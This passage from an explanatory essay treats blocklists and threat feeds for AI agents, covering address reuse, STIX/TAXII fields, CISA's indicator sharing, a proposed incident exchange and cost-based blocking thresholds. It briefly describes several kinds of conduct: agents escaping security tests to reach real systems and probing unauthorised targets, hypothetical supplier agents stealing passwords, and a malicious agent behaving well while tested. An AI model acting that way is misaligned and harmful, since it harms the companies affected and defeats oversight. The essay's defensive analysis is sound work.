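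Spamhaus claims "very low" false positives for its Zen list but gives no figure on its usage page. *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?* (Miller, 2022), a post on the website of the company that sells Spamhaus data, reports Virus Bulletin scores of 99.54% and 72.22% for two Spamhaus-branded services. An operator therefore can't judge how well a list works from its publisher alone.

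Email results also look good partly because so much of the tested mail was spam. The weakest product in the 2026 test, the open-source version of the Rspamd filter, caught 68% of the spam and refused 39 of the 1,177 legitimate messages, or 3.3%. But about 99% of the messages were spam, so only one refusal in 1,700 was a mistake. If a feed had the same error rates in the earlier example of 10,000 suppliers' agents, of which 100 are malicious, it would correctly list 68 agents and wrongly list 328, so about five in six entries would be false. Error rates that are tolerable when nearly all messages are spam could therefore make a feed useless in a market where most agents are honest.

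Spammers have also adapted. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing message that an attacker sent through the notification system of Jira, a widely used business tool, and another sent from what was probably a hijacked Microsoft 365 business account. Both passed the standard sender checks. Blocklisting the servers that sent these messages would also block a great deal of legitimate mail.

### When a true entry becomes false

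An entry can be correct on the day it is published and wrong a day later, because it names an address rather than the person using it. An internet provider may have many customers share one address at the same time, through network address translation (NAT). It may also assign an address to one customer today and another tomorrow, which is called dynamic addressing. Even a perfect review of the original evidence would not prevent the error in either case.

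Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, measured shared and reassigned addresses in 151 public blocklists, which listed 2.2 million addresses over 83 days. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If two different users answered from one address at the same time, at least two people were sharing it. To find reassigned addresses, they used 16 months of logs from small measurement devices on customers' internet connections to identify devices whose addresses changed about daily. They treated neighbouring addresses as reassigned too, which may overstate the number in some places.

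The researchers found 29,700 shared and 22,700 reassigned addresses on the lists. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address. The researchers could detect only two users behind most of the shared addresses, but they found 78 behind one. These are minimum figures, since the method misses anyone who doesn't use BitTorrent. They also count everyone a block could have affected, whether or not anyone blocked them.

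The reassigned addresses stayed on a list for three days on average. If an address changes hands daily, a three-day listing affects people who had nothing to do with the original offence for about two of those days. Shared addresses stayed for ten days on average, and the longest listings lasted the whole 44-day observation period. The listing of a shared address may be wrong about everyone except the one user who is sending spam. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a person who had to solve puzzles to enter any website protected by Cloudflare because someone else at the same address was running a spam campaign. Cloudflare advised getting a new address, which many people can't easily do.

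Many operators know about the problem and still block listed addresses. Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators and found that 59% used lists to block addresses directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about reuse, 76% thought that dynamic addressing made lists inaccurate, and 56% thought the same of shared addresses. During an attack that floods a website with traffic, an operator may reasonably accept that blocking will keep out some innocent visitors. For spam, the researchers suggest "greylisting" reused addresses, which means delaying their mail instead of refusing it.

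Short listings reduce the damage from mistaken entries. Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines recommend letting entries expire unless the reason for them persists. In their experience, entries on some automated lists are more likely to be wrong the longer it has been since the last detection. A publisher that detects abuse quickly can remove entries early with little risk, because it will soon relist a spammer who starts again, but one that depends on occasional reports can't count on doing so.

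### Agents that share or change an identity

Agents have more kinds of identifier than mail servers do, and most of them can be shared or change hands.

| What the entry names | Who else it can hit | How a true entry can become false |
|---|---|---|
| The host's internet address | Every agent on the same host | The hosting company gives the address to another customer |
| The model | Every agent built on that model | The developer corrects the fault in an update |
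| A key that identifies the agent | Every agent that uses the key | The operator removes the faulty agent but keeps the key for the others |
| The agent's name | Any agent with the same name | Another operator takes over the name |
| The hash of one software package | Everyone who runs that exact package | It stays true, but a changed package escapes it |

Suppose the sign-in supplier from the earlier example rents space on a service that hosts agents for 500 companies. Another company's agent steals passwords, and a publisher lists the host's address. Every purchasing agent that applies the entry will refuse the agents of all 500 companies. An entry against the model would be broader still, because it would cover agents with entirely different instructions, tools and owners. Such an entry makes sense as an advisory about a weakness they all share, but not as evidence that any one of them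 stole something.

A hash is the most precise of these identifiers. Li, Dunn and colleagues point out that publishers of file hashes only add entries, because the file behind a hash can't turn from malicious to harmless. Hashes suit lists of skills, which are files, better than lists of agents. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions and stored memory, so two copies of the same software may behave quite differently.

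An update can change an agent's behaviour while its name, key and owner stay the same. Internet addresses have no close parallel, since a blocklist entry for an address becomes wrong when the address passes to someone else. A supplier might repair its agent an hour after an incident and still be listed for weeks. An update can also make a harmless agent dangerous while its record stays clean. Including the agent's version and the time of the incident in an entry would help the purchasing agent judge whether the entry still applied. But a dishonest supplier could change only the version number, so the purchasing agent would also need some evidence of the repair.

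An entry's expiry date should therefore depend on what is listed. An entry for a shared host might last a day, and one for the hash of a malicious skill could last indefinitely.

### What carries over to lists of agents

Publishers of threat feeds still miss most attackers of some kinds, despite decades of practice and large networks of sensors. New lists of agents, which depend mainly on voluntary reports, are unlikely to have better coverage soon. A purchasing agent that finds no entry for a supplier has therefore learned very little and should still take its other precautions.

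The low error rates of the best mail lists are much less likely to carry over to lists of agents. Spammers send similar messages to huge numbers of people, so publishers can catch them with spamtraps, mailboxes that exist only to attract spam. Spamhaus uses automated tools to monitor both spamtraps and working mail servers for patterns typical of infected machines. But an accusation that an agent copied passwords may rest on one exchange that nobody else saw. Publishers could set up decoy accounts to test agents, but a malicious agent might behave well until it dealt with a customer who had something valuable to steal.

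Mail operators also find out about mistakes sooner. When a server refuses a message during delivery, the sender gets a notice straight away, and Outlook's notices, for example, name Spamhaus as the reason. A sender who knows the message mattered can telephone the recipient, whose mail operator may then hear of the error the same day. This doesn't always work, since Li, Lu and colleagues found notices that mentioned "many" lists without naming any. But the notices are common enough that researchers could use them to study blocking across hundreds of thousands of domains.

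Unlike mail servers, websites do not routinely tell blocked users which feed and entry caused the block, and Ramanathan and colleagues observe that network operators often fail to notice when they block innocent users. An agent that chooses another supplier without telling the rejected one is more like the website. The purchasing company has a working product and no reason to investigate. Agents could name the feed and entry in a refusal, as mail servers do, although this would also tell a real attacker which identity to abandon.

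Operators can test a list before they use it to block anyone. Lewis and Sergeant recommend trial periods and local monitoring for mail lists. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three lists of dangerous domains with a week of real lookups on a research network, a method that would suit such a trial. The operator of a purchasing agent could do the same with a feed by logging each match for a month while purchases went ahead under the usual checks. The log would show how many suppliers the feed would have blocked, but someone would still have to investigate how many of them deserved to be blocked. If the agent met only three listed suppliers in a month, even a careful investigation would reveal little about the feed's error rate.

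## Threat-sharing standards and the limits of automatic use

A DNSBL's reply contains little more than a reason code. Security teams that exchange warnings often also need to state when an entry lapses, how sure the publisher is and who may see it. They can use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a standard way to send those descriptions over the web. Both began with specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, according to OASIS (2021), the standards body that now maintains them. Either could carry entries about AI agents.

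### One indicator, field by field

Suppose a publisher lists the sign-in supplier's agent, which answers at agent.signin.example. In STIX the entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f2a9c1e-7b4d-4e8a-9c56-1d2e3f4a5b6c",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Sign-in agent that copies passwords",
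  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'agent.signin.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-08T09:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 85,
  "revoked": false,
  "object_marking_refs": [
    "marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"]
}
```

The field names and their rules come from OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025).

The **pattern** is what the consuming agent looks for, in this case any contact with that domain. STIX has built-in types for files, internet addresses, domains, user accounts and certificates, but none for AI agents, so the publisher has to name something the agent uses. If the supplier also runs a harmless support agent at the same domain, the entry covers that agent too. The publisher could define a new type for agents, but software that doesn't recognise the type may ignore it. STIX patterns can require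 several things at once, which the rules in SHIELD.md cannot, but the simplest conforming software doesn't have to support patterns that combine separate observations.

The validity dates let an agent lift a block without hearing from the publisher again, so this entry lapses after a week even if the publisher has gone out of business. The end date is optional, though, and an indicator without one has no time limit. OASIS's example, the hash of a Poison Ivy malware file, has no end date. That suits a hash, but an operator could set a default lifetime for domains.

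Only an entry's creator can revoke it, and revocation is permanent. Conforming software must track versions, but the standard has no rule for what to do with revoked data, so an agent could accept the revocation and still leave its block in place. Revocation also applies to copies that another publisher passes on unchanged, because they keep the original identifier. A publisher that changes anything must issue a new identifier, and the original creator cannot revoke that version. The second publisher should link its version to the original, and a careful agent would follow the link to check whether the original has been revoked.

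The **marking** in the last field restricts sharing. Its long identifier stands for amber in the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colours to show how widely recipients may share information. Amber roughly limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation and those of its clients who need to know. The purchasing agent therefore could not warn other buyers or tell the supplier which entry caused the refusal, even though the supplier might be able to show that the entry was wrong. OASIS also makes support for markings optional, so an agent's software could meet the standard and still pass the entry to anyone.

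Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), the publisher keeps its entries in a collection on a server, and consumers request them over an encrypted connection. The standard reserves names for channels that would push entries to consumers, but does not yet define those channels. Consumers therefore receive a correction only when they next request it, as in MoltThreats. A TAXII client can also request a single entry, so a purchasing agent could poll the whole collection daily and recheck the supplier's entry immediately before refusing to buy. That one extra request would catch most withdrawals.

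### What the confidence value leaves open

The confidence value is a whole number from 0 to 100 that shows how sure the creator is that its data are correct. Many analysts grade claims in words or on shorter scales, so STIX includes conversion tables. Suppose analysts at four publishers all think the accusation against the supplier is 75% likely to be true, and each picks the grade whose range includes 75.

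| The publisher's scale | Grade | Value in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| None, low, medium, high | High | 85 |
| 0 to 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Admiralty credibility, a military scheme for grading reports | Probably true | 70 |
| Words of Estimative Probability, used by intelligence analysts | Likely | 70 |

An agent with MoltThreats' threshold of 0.85 would block on the first publisher's entry but ask a person about the other three, solely because of rounding.

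The same STIX confidence value can stand for different claims. On the Admiralty scale, 90 means that other sources have confirmed the report. In Words of Estimative Probability, it means "highly likely", which could be one analyst's opinion. The entry has no standard field for the scale, so an agent can't tell which meaning applies. The value is also optional, and an entry without one may come from a publisher who is certain or from one who graded the report "truth cannot be judged", which STIX converts to no value.

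An operator could work out how reliable a particular publisher's score of 85 is by checking how many of that publisher's past entries at that level proved correct. Few operators will have enough confirmed cases to do this soon for accusations against agents.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score isn't enough to decide how to respond, because a publisher may be 95% sure that an attacker used a certain host while nearly everyone else on that host is harmless. In STIX, a publisher can link an indicator to a "course of action" object, but OASIS describes that object as a stub. It holds a written description, and its field for automatic actions is only a placeholder. The publisher can also link an indicator to the observations behind it, but doesn't have to. The supplier's entry above is complete under the standard, although it contains no evidence and no recommendation.

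MoltThreats goes further by putting BLOCK, APPROVE or LOG in every entry, which is convenient for operators who have no policy of their own. But the publisher doesn't know what each reader has at stake. A 75% chance of theft is more than enough reason to stop for a company about to give the supplier access to every customer's account, but it hardly matters to an agent that only wants to read the supplier's public price list. STIX rightly leaves this decision to the operator, though an operator who never makes it will probably end up with software that treats every match alike.

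### Ten years of Automated Indicator Sharing

The largest public test of these standards is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service for government bodies and companies. It is run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It began in March 2016, after Congress passed a law to encourage sharing. Participants can submit indicators, and CISA distributes them in machine-readable form. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) provides the yearly figures.

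| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of items shared depended on very few contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined in March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. The total probably counts most of the company's items twice, because it adds the collections together and the company put more than 4 million items into each. Without the company, the open collection would have grown only from about 514,000 items to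 roughly 545,000.

Most participants only received data. Two of 188 shared indicators in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS in those years. The AIS manager spent half of her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

The inspectors also asked 17 participants about quality. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and some had received false positives or unusable entries. Six had to add information from other sources. Only five called the programme effective or helpful. In an earlier review, some recipients often could not tell whether they were meant to act on an indicator or only be aware of it, and a bare STIX indicator does not specify this. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing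 Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) covered a further review in which the inspectors again found that participants did not consistently get adequate indicators.

Later findings are more favourable but rest on little evidence. For the 2025 report, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found AIS useful, but dissatisfied participants may already have left. The inspectors also examined 34 indicators from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately, but CISA shared more than 11 million items in those two years.

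None of these figures measures how many recipients blocked anything automatically, or how many harmless parties they blocked. CISA's answers to the inspectors suggest that automatic use was limited. Many security products didn't support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, which made it hard for agencies to load the indicators into their tools. Some recipients had sensors with little storage and avoided data that wasn't sorted by industry. To help recipients choose, CISA began attaching its own opinion score to indicators, and participants could filter by score before using them. CISA removes contributors' names, so recipients can't judge an indicator by who reported it. A human reviews indicators that may contain personal data, but recipients have to rely mainly on the score and their own checks to judge accuracy.

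Another government system, Einstein 3 Accelerated, did automatically block attacks on civilian agencies' networks. CISA retired it in December 2023 and replaced it with a service that filters domain lookups. CISA had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their assumed successes justified. The replacement also blocks automatically, so this conclusion counts against secret data rather than automatic blocking. Secrecy is also a problem for lists of agents, because a supplier can't contest evidence it isn't allowed to see.

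The law behind AIS, which also gives companies some legal protection when they share indicators, was due to expire on 30 September 2025. CISA told the inspectors that it had no near-term plans to close the service, which costs about $1 million a month. It promised to finish weighing the service's costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, and planned to make AIS part of a broader exchange if it kept the service.

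### Checks between a match and a block

Practitioners have added their own safeguards. MISP, a widely used open-source platform for sharing threat data, comes with "warning lists" of well-known resources that people often report by mistake, such as public DNS servers, popular websites and the address ranges of large cloud companies. When a new indicator matches one of these lists, MISP displays a warning, and an operator can exclude all matches from the data sent to firewalls. These lists would catch many of the popular sites that Li, Dunn and colleagues found on threat feeds.

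An indicator that matches a warning list may still be correct, because attackers use popular services too. An operator that dropped every match would miss a thief who used webhook.site, as in PromptIntel's example. It would be better to hold these entries until a person has reviewed them.

Warning lists also protect only well-known organizations. A similar list for agents might include the biggest payment and cloud companies, and would prevent the mistakes that affect the most customers. It would not protect a sign-in supplier with 40 customers, which is also less likely to have a contact at the publisher or a lawyer who could write to the publisher.

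RFC 9424, a guide to indicators that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, describes a different trade-off, in which the indicators that last longest are usually less precise. It ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. File hashes are the easiest to replace, since any change to a file produces a new hash. Internet addresses and domains take somewhat more effort, and an attacker's tools and habits take the most. A hash identifies one file, whereas a habit such as "reads many passwords in a short time" also fits a legitimate agent moving accounts to a new system.

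This is a reason to match the response to the type of indicator. An agent can safely refuse a package whose hash is on a trusted list, but it shouldn't expect the block to work for long. A behavioural indicator could remain useful for years, but a match is better treated as a reason to look more closely. Agent names have the weaknesses of both, since they are easy to change and not unique. An identity tied to a registered company would be harder to replace, so an entry against it would be more useful, but also more damaging if wrong.

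RFC 9424 also recommends sending context with an indicator, such as its role in the attack and when someone last saw it, so that defenders can choose between logging, monitoring and blocking. The AIS participants had asked for similar context. STIX can carry it, so the shortage in AIS was at least partly due to contributors not supplying it. CISA officials noted that some agencies were reluctant to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders. Publishers of agent feeds will probably encounter the same reluctance, especially if they depend on volunteers.

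### SAFE: investigating before publishing

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect that context first and publish later. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed it on 4 August 2026, after a series of cases in which AI agents got out of controlled security tests and reached real companies' systems. The proposal is a request for comments, not a finished standard or a working exchange. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited anyone to comment or suggest changes.

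As Axios describes the draft, members would have to report an incident when an AI system:

- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. Krell, the security specialist whom Muncaster interviewed, expected these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Members would have to report an incident regardless of the agent's intent, even if the agent attacked a real company because it believed the company was part of a simulation.

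The draft sets out four steps:

1. The member notifies affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
2. Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential first report.
3. Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report, where that is appropriate.
4. Within 90 days, it provides an update on repairs.

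The member also has to preserve the agent's prompts, the trace of its steps, its tool calls, and its identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software around a model that has access to everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Such records would help when an investigator can't reproduce what the agent did. If the sign-in supplier's agent copied passwords, its tool calls would probably show it. If the other customer's agent misread an error message, the same records could clear the supplier. The records would also contain customers' secrets, so a public feed could never include them in full.

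The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which is often informal, from incident reporting, which involves formal notification. SAFE would combine the two by making membership voluntary but requiring members to meet deadlines. AIS had no such duties, and most of its members contributed nothing. Deadlines might lead more members to contribute, but companies that dislike them could decline to join.

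SAFE would be much too slow to stop a purchase. If the theft happened on a Monday, a MoltThreats user's agent could file a report that afternoon, and other agents could start blocking once the maintainers had reviewed it and the agents had next polled for updates. A SAFE member would have until Friday to send its confidential report. Existing customers would hear sooner than the public, but everyone else, including a company about to become a customer, might learn nothing for a month.

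The two systems also get their reports from different sources. A feed takes accusations from outsiders, whereas SAFE would rely largely on companies reporting incidents that involve their own systems. These reports would be more credible because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, although it might play down the details. But a supplier that steals passwords on purpose won't join SAFE or preserve the evidence. SAFE is therefore best suited to accidents at honest companies, and buyers would still need another way to learn about malicious suppliers.

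SAFE may also publish machine-readable policies and detection rules based on its analysis. Most would presumably describe recurring failures, such as giving an agent broader permissions than its task requires, and an operator could test them before use. But a rule that identified one supplier's agent would work as a blocklist entry, and SAFE would need a way to withdraw it.

A publisher could combine a feed with an investigation using fields that STIX already has. It could list the supplier on Monday with an end date on Friday and a recommendation to use dummy accounts until then. If the supplier produced records that cleared it, the publisher would revoke the entry. If the records confirmed the theft, or the supplier refused to produce any, the publisher could extend the entry and recommend a stronger response. Publishers would have to do more work for each accusation, and some could not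 get through their reports by Friday. Entries they had not reviewed would lapse, and a real thief could trade again until the publisher caught up.

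## When a listing justifies a block

An investigation may take days, and the purchasing agent usually has to act before it ends. Whether the agent should refuse the sign-in supplier in the meantime depends on how likely the accusation is to be true and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The blocking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the supplier's agent is harmful, *L* the loss from dealing with a harmful agent, and *B* the loss from refusing a harmless one. Buying has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

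*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If password theft would be ten times as bad for the company as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1/11 (about 9%), so the company should refuse some suppliers that are probably honest.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and applies it to card payments. In the example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

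An operator has to measure both losses from the same baseline, and Elkan shows that this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the second-choice sign-in service costs the company 10 more than the first choice, and a theft would cost 110. *L* is then 100, because refusing a thief saves 110 but still costs the extra 10. An operator who used 110 would set the threshold slightly too low.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the same formula to security alerts, counting a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. In their simulation, analysts who acted only when the software showed at least 70% confidence missed significantly more attacks than analysts who used the formula's 9% threshold. But acting on an alert in the simulation meant investigating it, which harms nobody if the alert is false.

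### How much one listing proves

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is harmful, and a feed lists 90% of harmful agents and 0.5% of harmless ones. Among a million agents, the feed would list 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The probability that a listed agent is harmful is therefore 900/5,895, or about 15%. A listing then justifies a block only if *L* is more than about 5.5 times *B*.

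The same calculation is shorter when done in odds. Before the listing, the odds that the supplier's agent is harmful are 1 to 999. The feed is 180 times as likely to list a harmful agent as a harmless one (90% versus 0.5%), so a listing raises the odds to 180 to 999.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that raises alarms about possible attacks on a computer. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm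 rate means in practice.

A confidence value can hide the same problem. Suppose a publisher tuned its scoring software on test cases in which half of the agents were malicious, and the software scores the supplier's agent at 85%. Elkan shows how to correct such a score for a population with a different base rate. In a market where one agent in 1,000 is malicious, the corrected score is about 0.6%, if the evidence looks the same in the market as in the test.

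### When a second feed agrees

Suppose a second feed of equal quality also lists the supplier's agent. If the two feeds make their errors independently, the second listing multiplies the odds by 180 again, and the probability rises to about 97%. If the second feed copies every entry from the first, it would have listed the agent whether or not the accusation was true, and the probability stays at 15%. Most pairs of feeds probably fall between these two cases.

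| What the second feed does | Probability that the agent is harmful |
|---|---|
| Lists it on independent evidence | 97% |
| Lists it, and copies a random tenth of the first feed's entries | 61% |
| Lists it, and copies a random half of them | 25% |
| Lists it, and copies all of them | 15% |
| Omits it, and independently catches 90% of harmful agents | 2% |
| Omits it, and independently catches 10% of harmful agents | 14% |

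Even a little copying between feeds does a lot of damage. Independent feeds would almost never make the same mistake, so a few copied entries account for most of the mistakes they share. The last two rows matter because most entries in measured threat feeds appeared in only one feed. An omission from a typical feed barely changes the odds, though one from a feed with excellent coverage would be a good reason to go ahead with the purchase.

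For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for the discount. If *k* reports have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent reports. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports could be worth more than two. The figures for yes-or-no reports such as listings differ somewhat. In the researchers' example, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.7 independent ones, where the formula gives 1.9.

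Strong models can do this arithmetic when they are given exact figures for how the reports depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali gave models 2,976 problems in which two sources made three reports each. With exact figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability almost every time. With only a verbal description of the dependence, they came that close in just 319 and 435 of 998 problems, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, gave three fully dependent reports almost as much weight as three independent ones. Telling Haiku to count each source only once corrected this, but the same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the extra reports contained some new information.

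A purchasing agent will rarely have exact figures. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) warns of an "echo chamber" in which the same information returns many times, and notes that a report's metadata rarely reveals what other sources fed into it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested how models respond to such repetition by showing them false claims about invented people, either in one news report or in three identical copies from different outlets. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three copies. When a note explained that all three copies came from one source, phi4 still accepted 82%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

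Text-matching software can't be relied on to find the copies. Metales and colleagues had three models reword 200 articles each, and their text-matching detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Comparing the feeds' past mistakes may work better. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) explains that a false value shared by two sources is strong evidence of copying, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. If two independent feeds each wrongly listed 0.5% of 100,000 harmless agents, they would share only two or three of those errors. An operator who found 200 shared errors should treat the two feeds as little more than one source.

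Publishers that never copy each other can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Two publishers that use similar models to review reports may therefore both accept the same weak accusation. But *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) found that giving an agreeing group less weight lowers accuracy when that group is right. An operator who can't tell how two feeds are related could treat their agreement as a reason to investigate further.

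### Paying for a check first

Checking is often better than either buying or refusing. Suppose *B* is 10, *L* is 100, and one feed lists the supplier. The expected cost is about 8.5 for refusing (85% of 10) and about 15 for buying. A completely reliable check prevents both mistakes, so it is worth doing if its cost *V* is below 8.5.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a check clears 10% of harmful agents and flags 5% of harmless ones, those errors have an expected loss of about 2, so the check is worth running only if the loss from running it is below about 6.5.

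A reliable check is better than buying when *p* is above *V*/*L*, and better than refusing when *p* is below 1 − *V*/*B*. If the check costs 2, the agent should buy when *p* is below 2%, check when it is between 2% and 80%, and refuse when it is above 80%. The agent should therefore check after one listing, which puts *p* at 15%, and refuse without checking after two independent listings, which put it at 97%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar rule for doctors, who should test a patient when the probability of disease is above one threshold and treat without testing when it is above a second, higher one.

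Banks face the lower of these thresholds when they examine transfers. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) assigns a fixed administrative cost, for example €10, to flagging a transfer, whether or not it is fraudulent. The bank should flag a transfer when the probability of fraud is above €10 divided by the amount, so a 10% chance is enough for any transfer above €100.

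These thresholds also help to judge the MoltThreats rule, which blocks at a confidence of 0.85 or above and otherwise usually asks for approval. A threshold of 0.85 is much more reasonable for choosing between blocking and asking than for choosing between blocking and continuing. If the confidence value is an accurate probability and the person answers correctly, 0.85 is the right point to switch from asking to blocking when asking is 15% as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the only alternative to blocking were to continue, 0.85 would make sense only for someone who thought a wrongful refusal nearly six times as bad as a theft.

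Agents can do better by estimating these costs than by using one fixed threshold. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models ask a question only if the answer was likely to improve the decision by more than the cost of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and shopping, this matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Most of the questions were meant to find out what a user wanted, so the method may work less well for questioning a supplier accused of theft, who has more reason to lie than a user choosing a flight.

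### Delay and actions that cannot be undone

An agent deciding whether to check should count the time the check takes. Suppose interrupting a manager for an answer counts as a loss of 3, and each hour of waiting adds 0.5. The total loss reaches 8.5 after 11 hours. If the manager is away until tomorrow afternoon, the agent should choose another supplier now.

The delay does less harm if the agent has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one manager and can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early and, for example, build the rest of the website while the manager looks into the supplier. But the manager's attention is limited, and a question about a cheap purchase may hold up a more important question. Wang and colleagues show that no ranking based on each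 task separately can always put the questions in the best order.

If the company already uses the supplier, waiting can also let a theft continue. Suppose a thief would do 10 units of damage an hour, and suspending the service would do 0.5. If the probability of theft is 15%, the expected damage from continuing is 1.5 units an hour, so the agent should suspend the service while it checks. A short suspension requires much weaker evidence than cancelling the contract, because a mistaken suspension does so little harm.

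Waiting is especially valuable before an irreversible action. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying such an action "quasi-option value", a concept the OECD credits to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974). Suppose the publisher will confirm or withdraw the entry tomorrow, and a day's delay costs 3. Waiting is then better than refusing today, which has an expected cost of 8.5, and better than handing over passwords that the company can't take back. But if the supplier's offer expires tonight, waiting has the same result as refusing.

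A block can also be hard to undo. Choosing a different supplier for a new website can usually be reversed for a while, but deleting an existing supplier's accounts may lock out every customer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections available later, so the harm it does includes all its later effects. An operator should count those effects in *B* for a wrongful block and in *L* for a harmful purchase.

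*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a simple way to apply this to agents. It sorts tool calls into five classes by whether the agent could reverse or compensate for their effects, and three of the classes require approval by default. The classes are meant to supplement judgments of severity, because a purchase that can be fully refunded could still expose every customer's password.

### Losses that fall on the supplier

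So far *B* has included only the purchasing company's own loss. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs an innocent supplier 20. The combined loss is then 30, which raises the threshold to 30/130, or about 23%. An operator who counts only the purchasing company's loss still uses 9%, so between 9% and 23% the operator's agent refuses suppliers even though buying would do less harm overall.

A single listing, at 15%, falls in that range. The table compares the expected costs, with a reliable check that costs 12.

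| Choice | Cost to the purchasing company | Cost to an innocent supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 8.5 | 16.9 | 25.4 |
| Buy | 15.3 | 0 | 15.3 |
| Check first | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Refusing is the cheapest option for the purchasing company but the most expensive overall. The company would also decline to buy a check, even though the check would be worth its price to the two companies combined. But an innocent supplier would gladly pay 12 to avoid losing 20, so a purchasing agent could offer to reconsider if the supplier paid for an independent check. A thief would have much less reason to accept, since the check would expose it.

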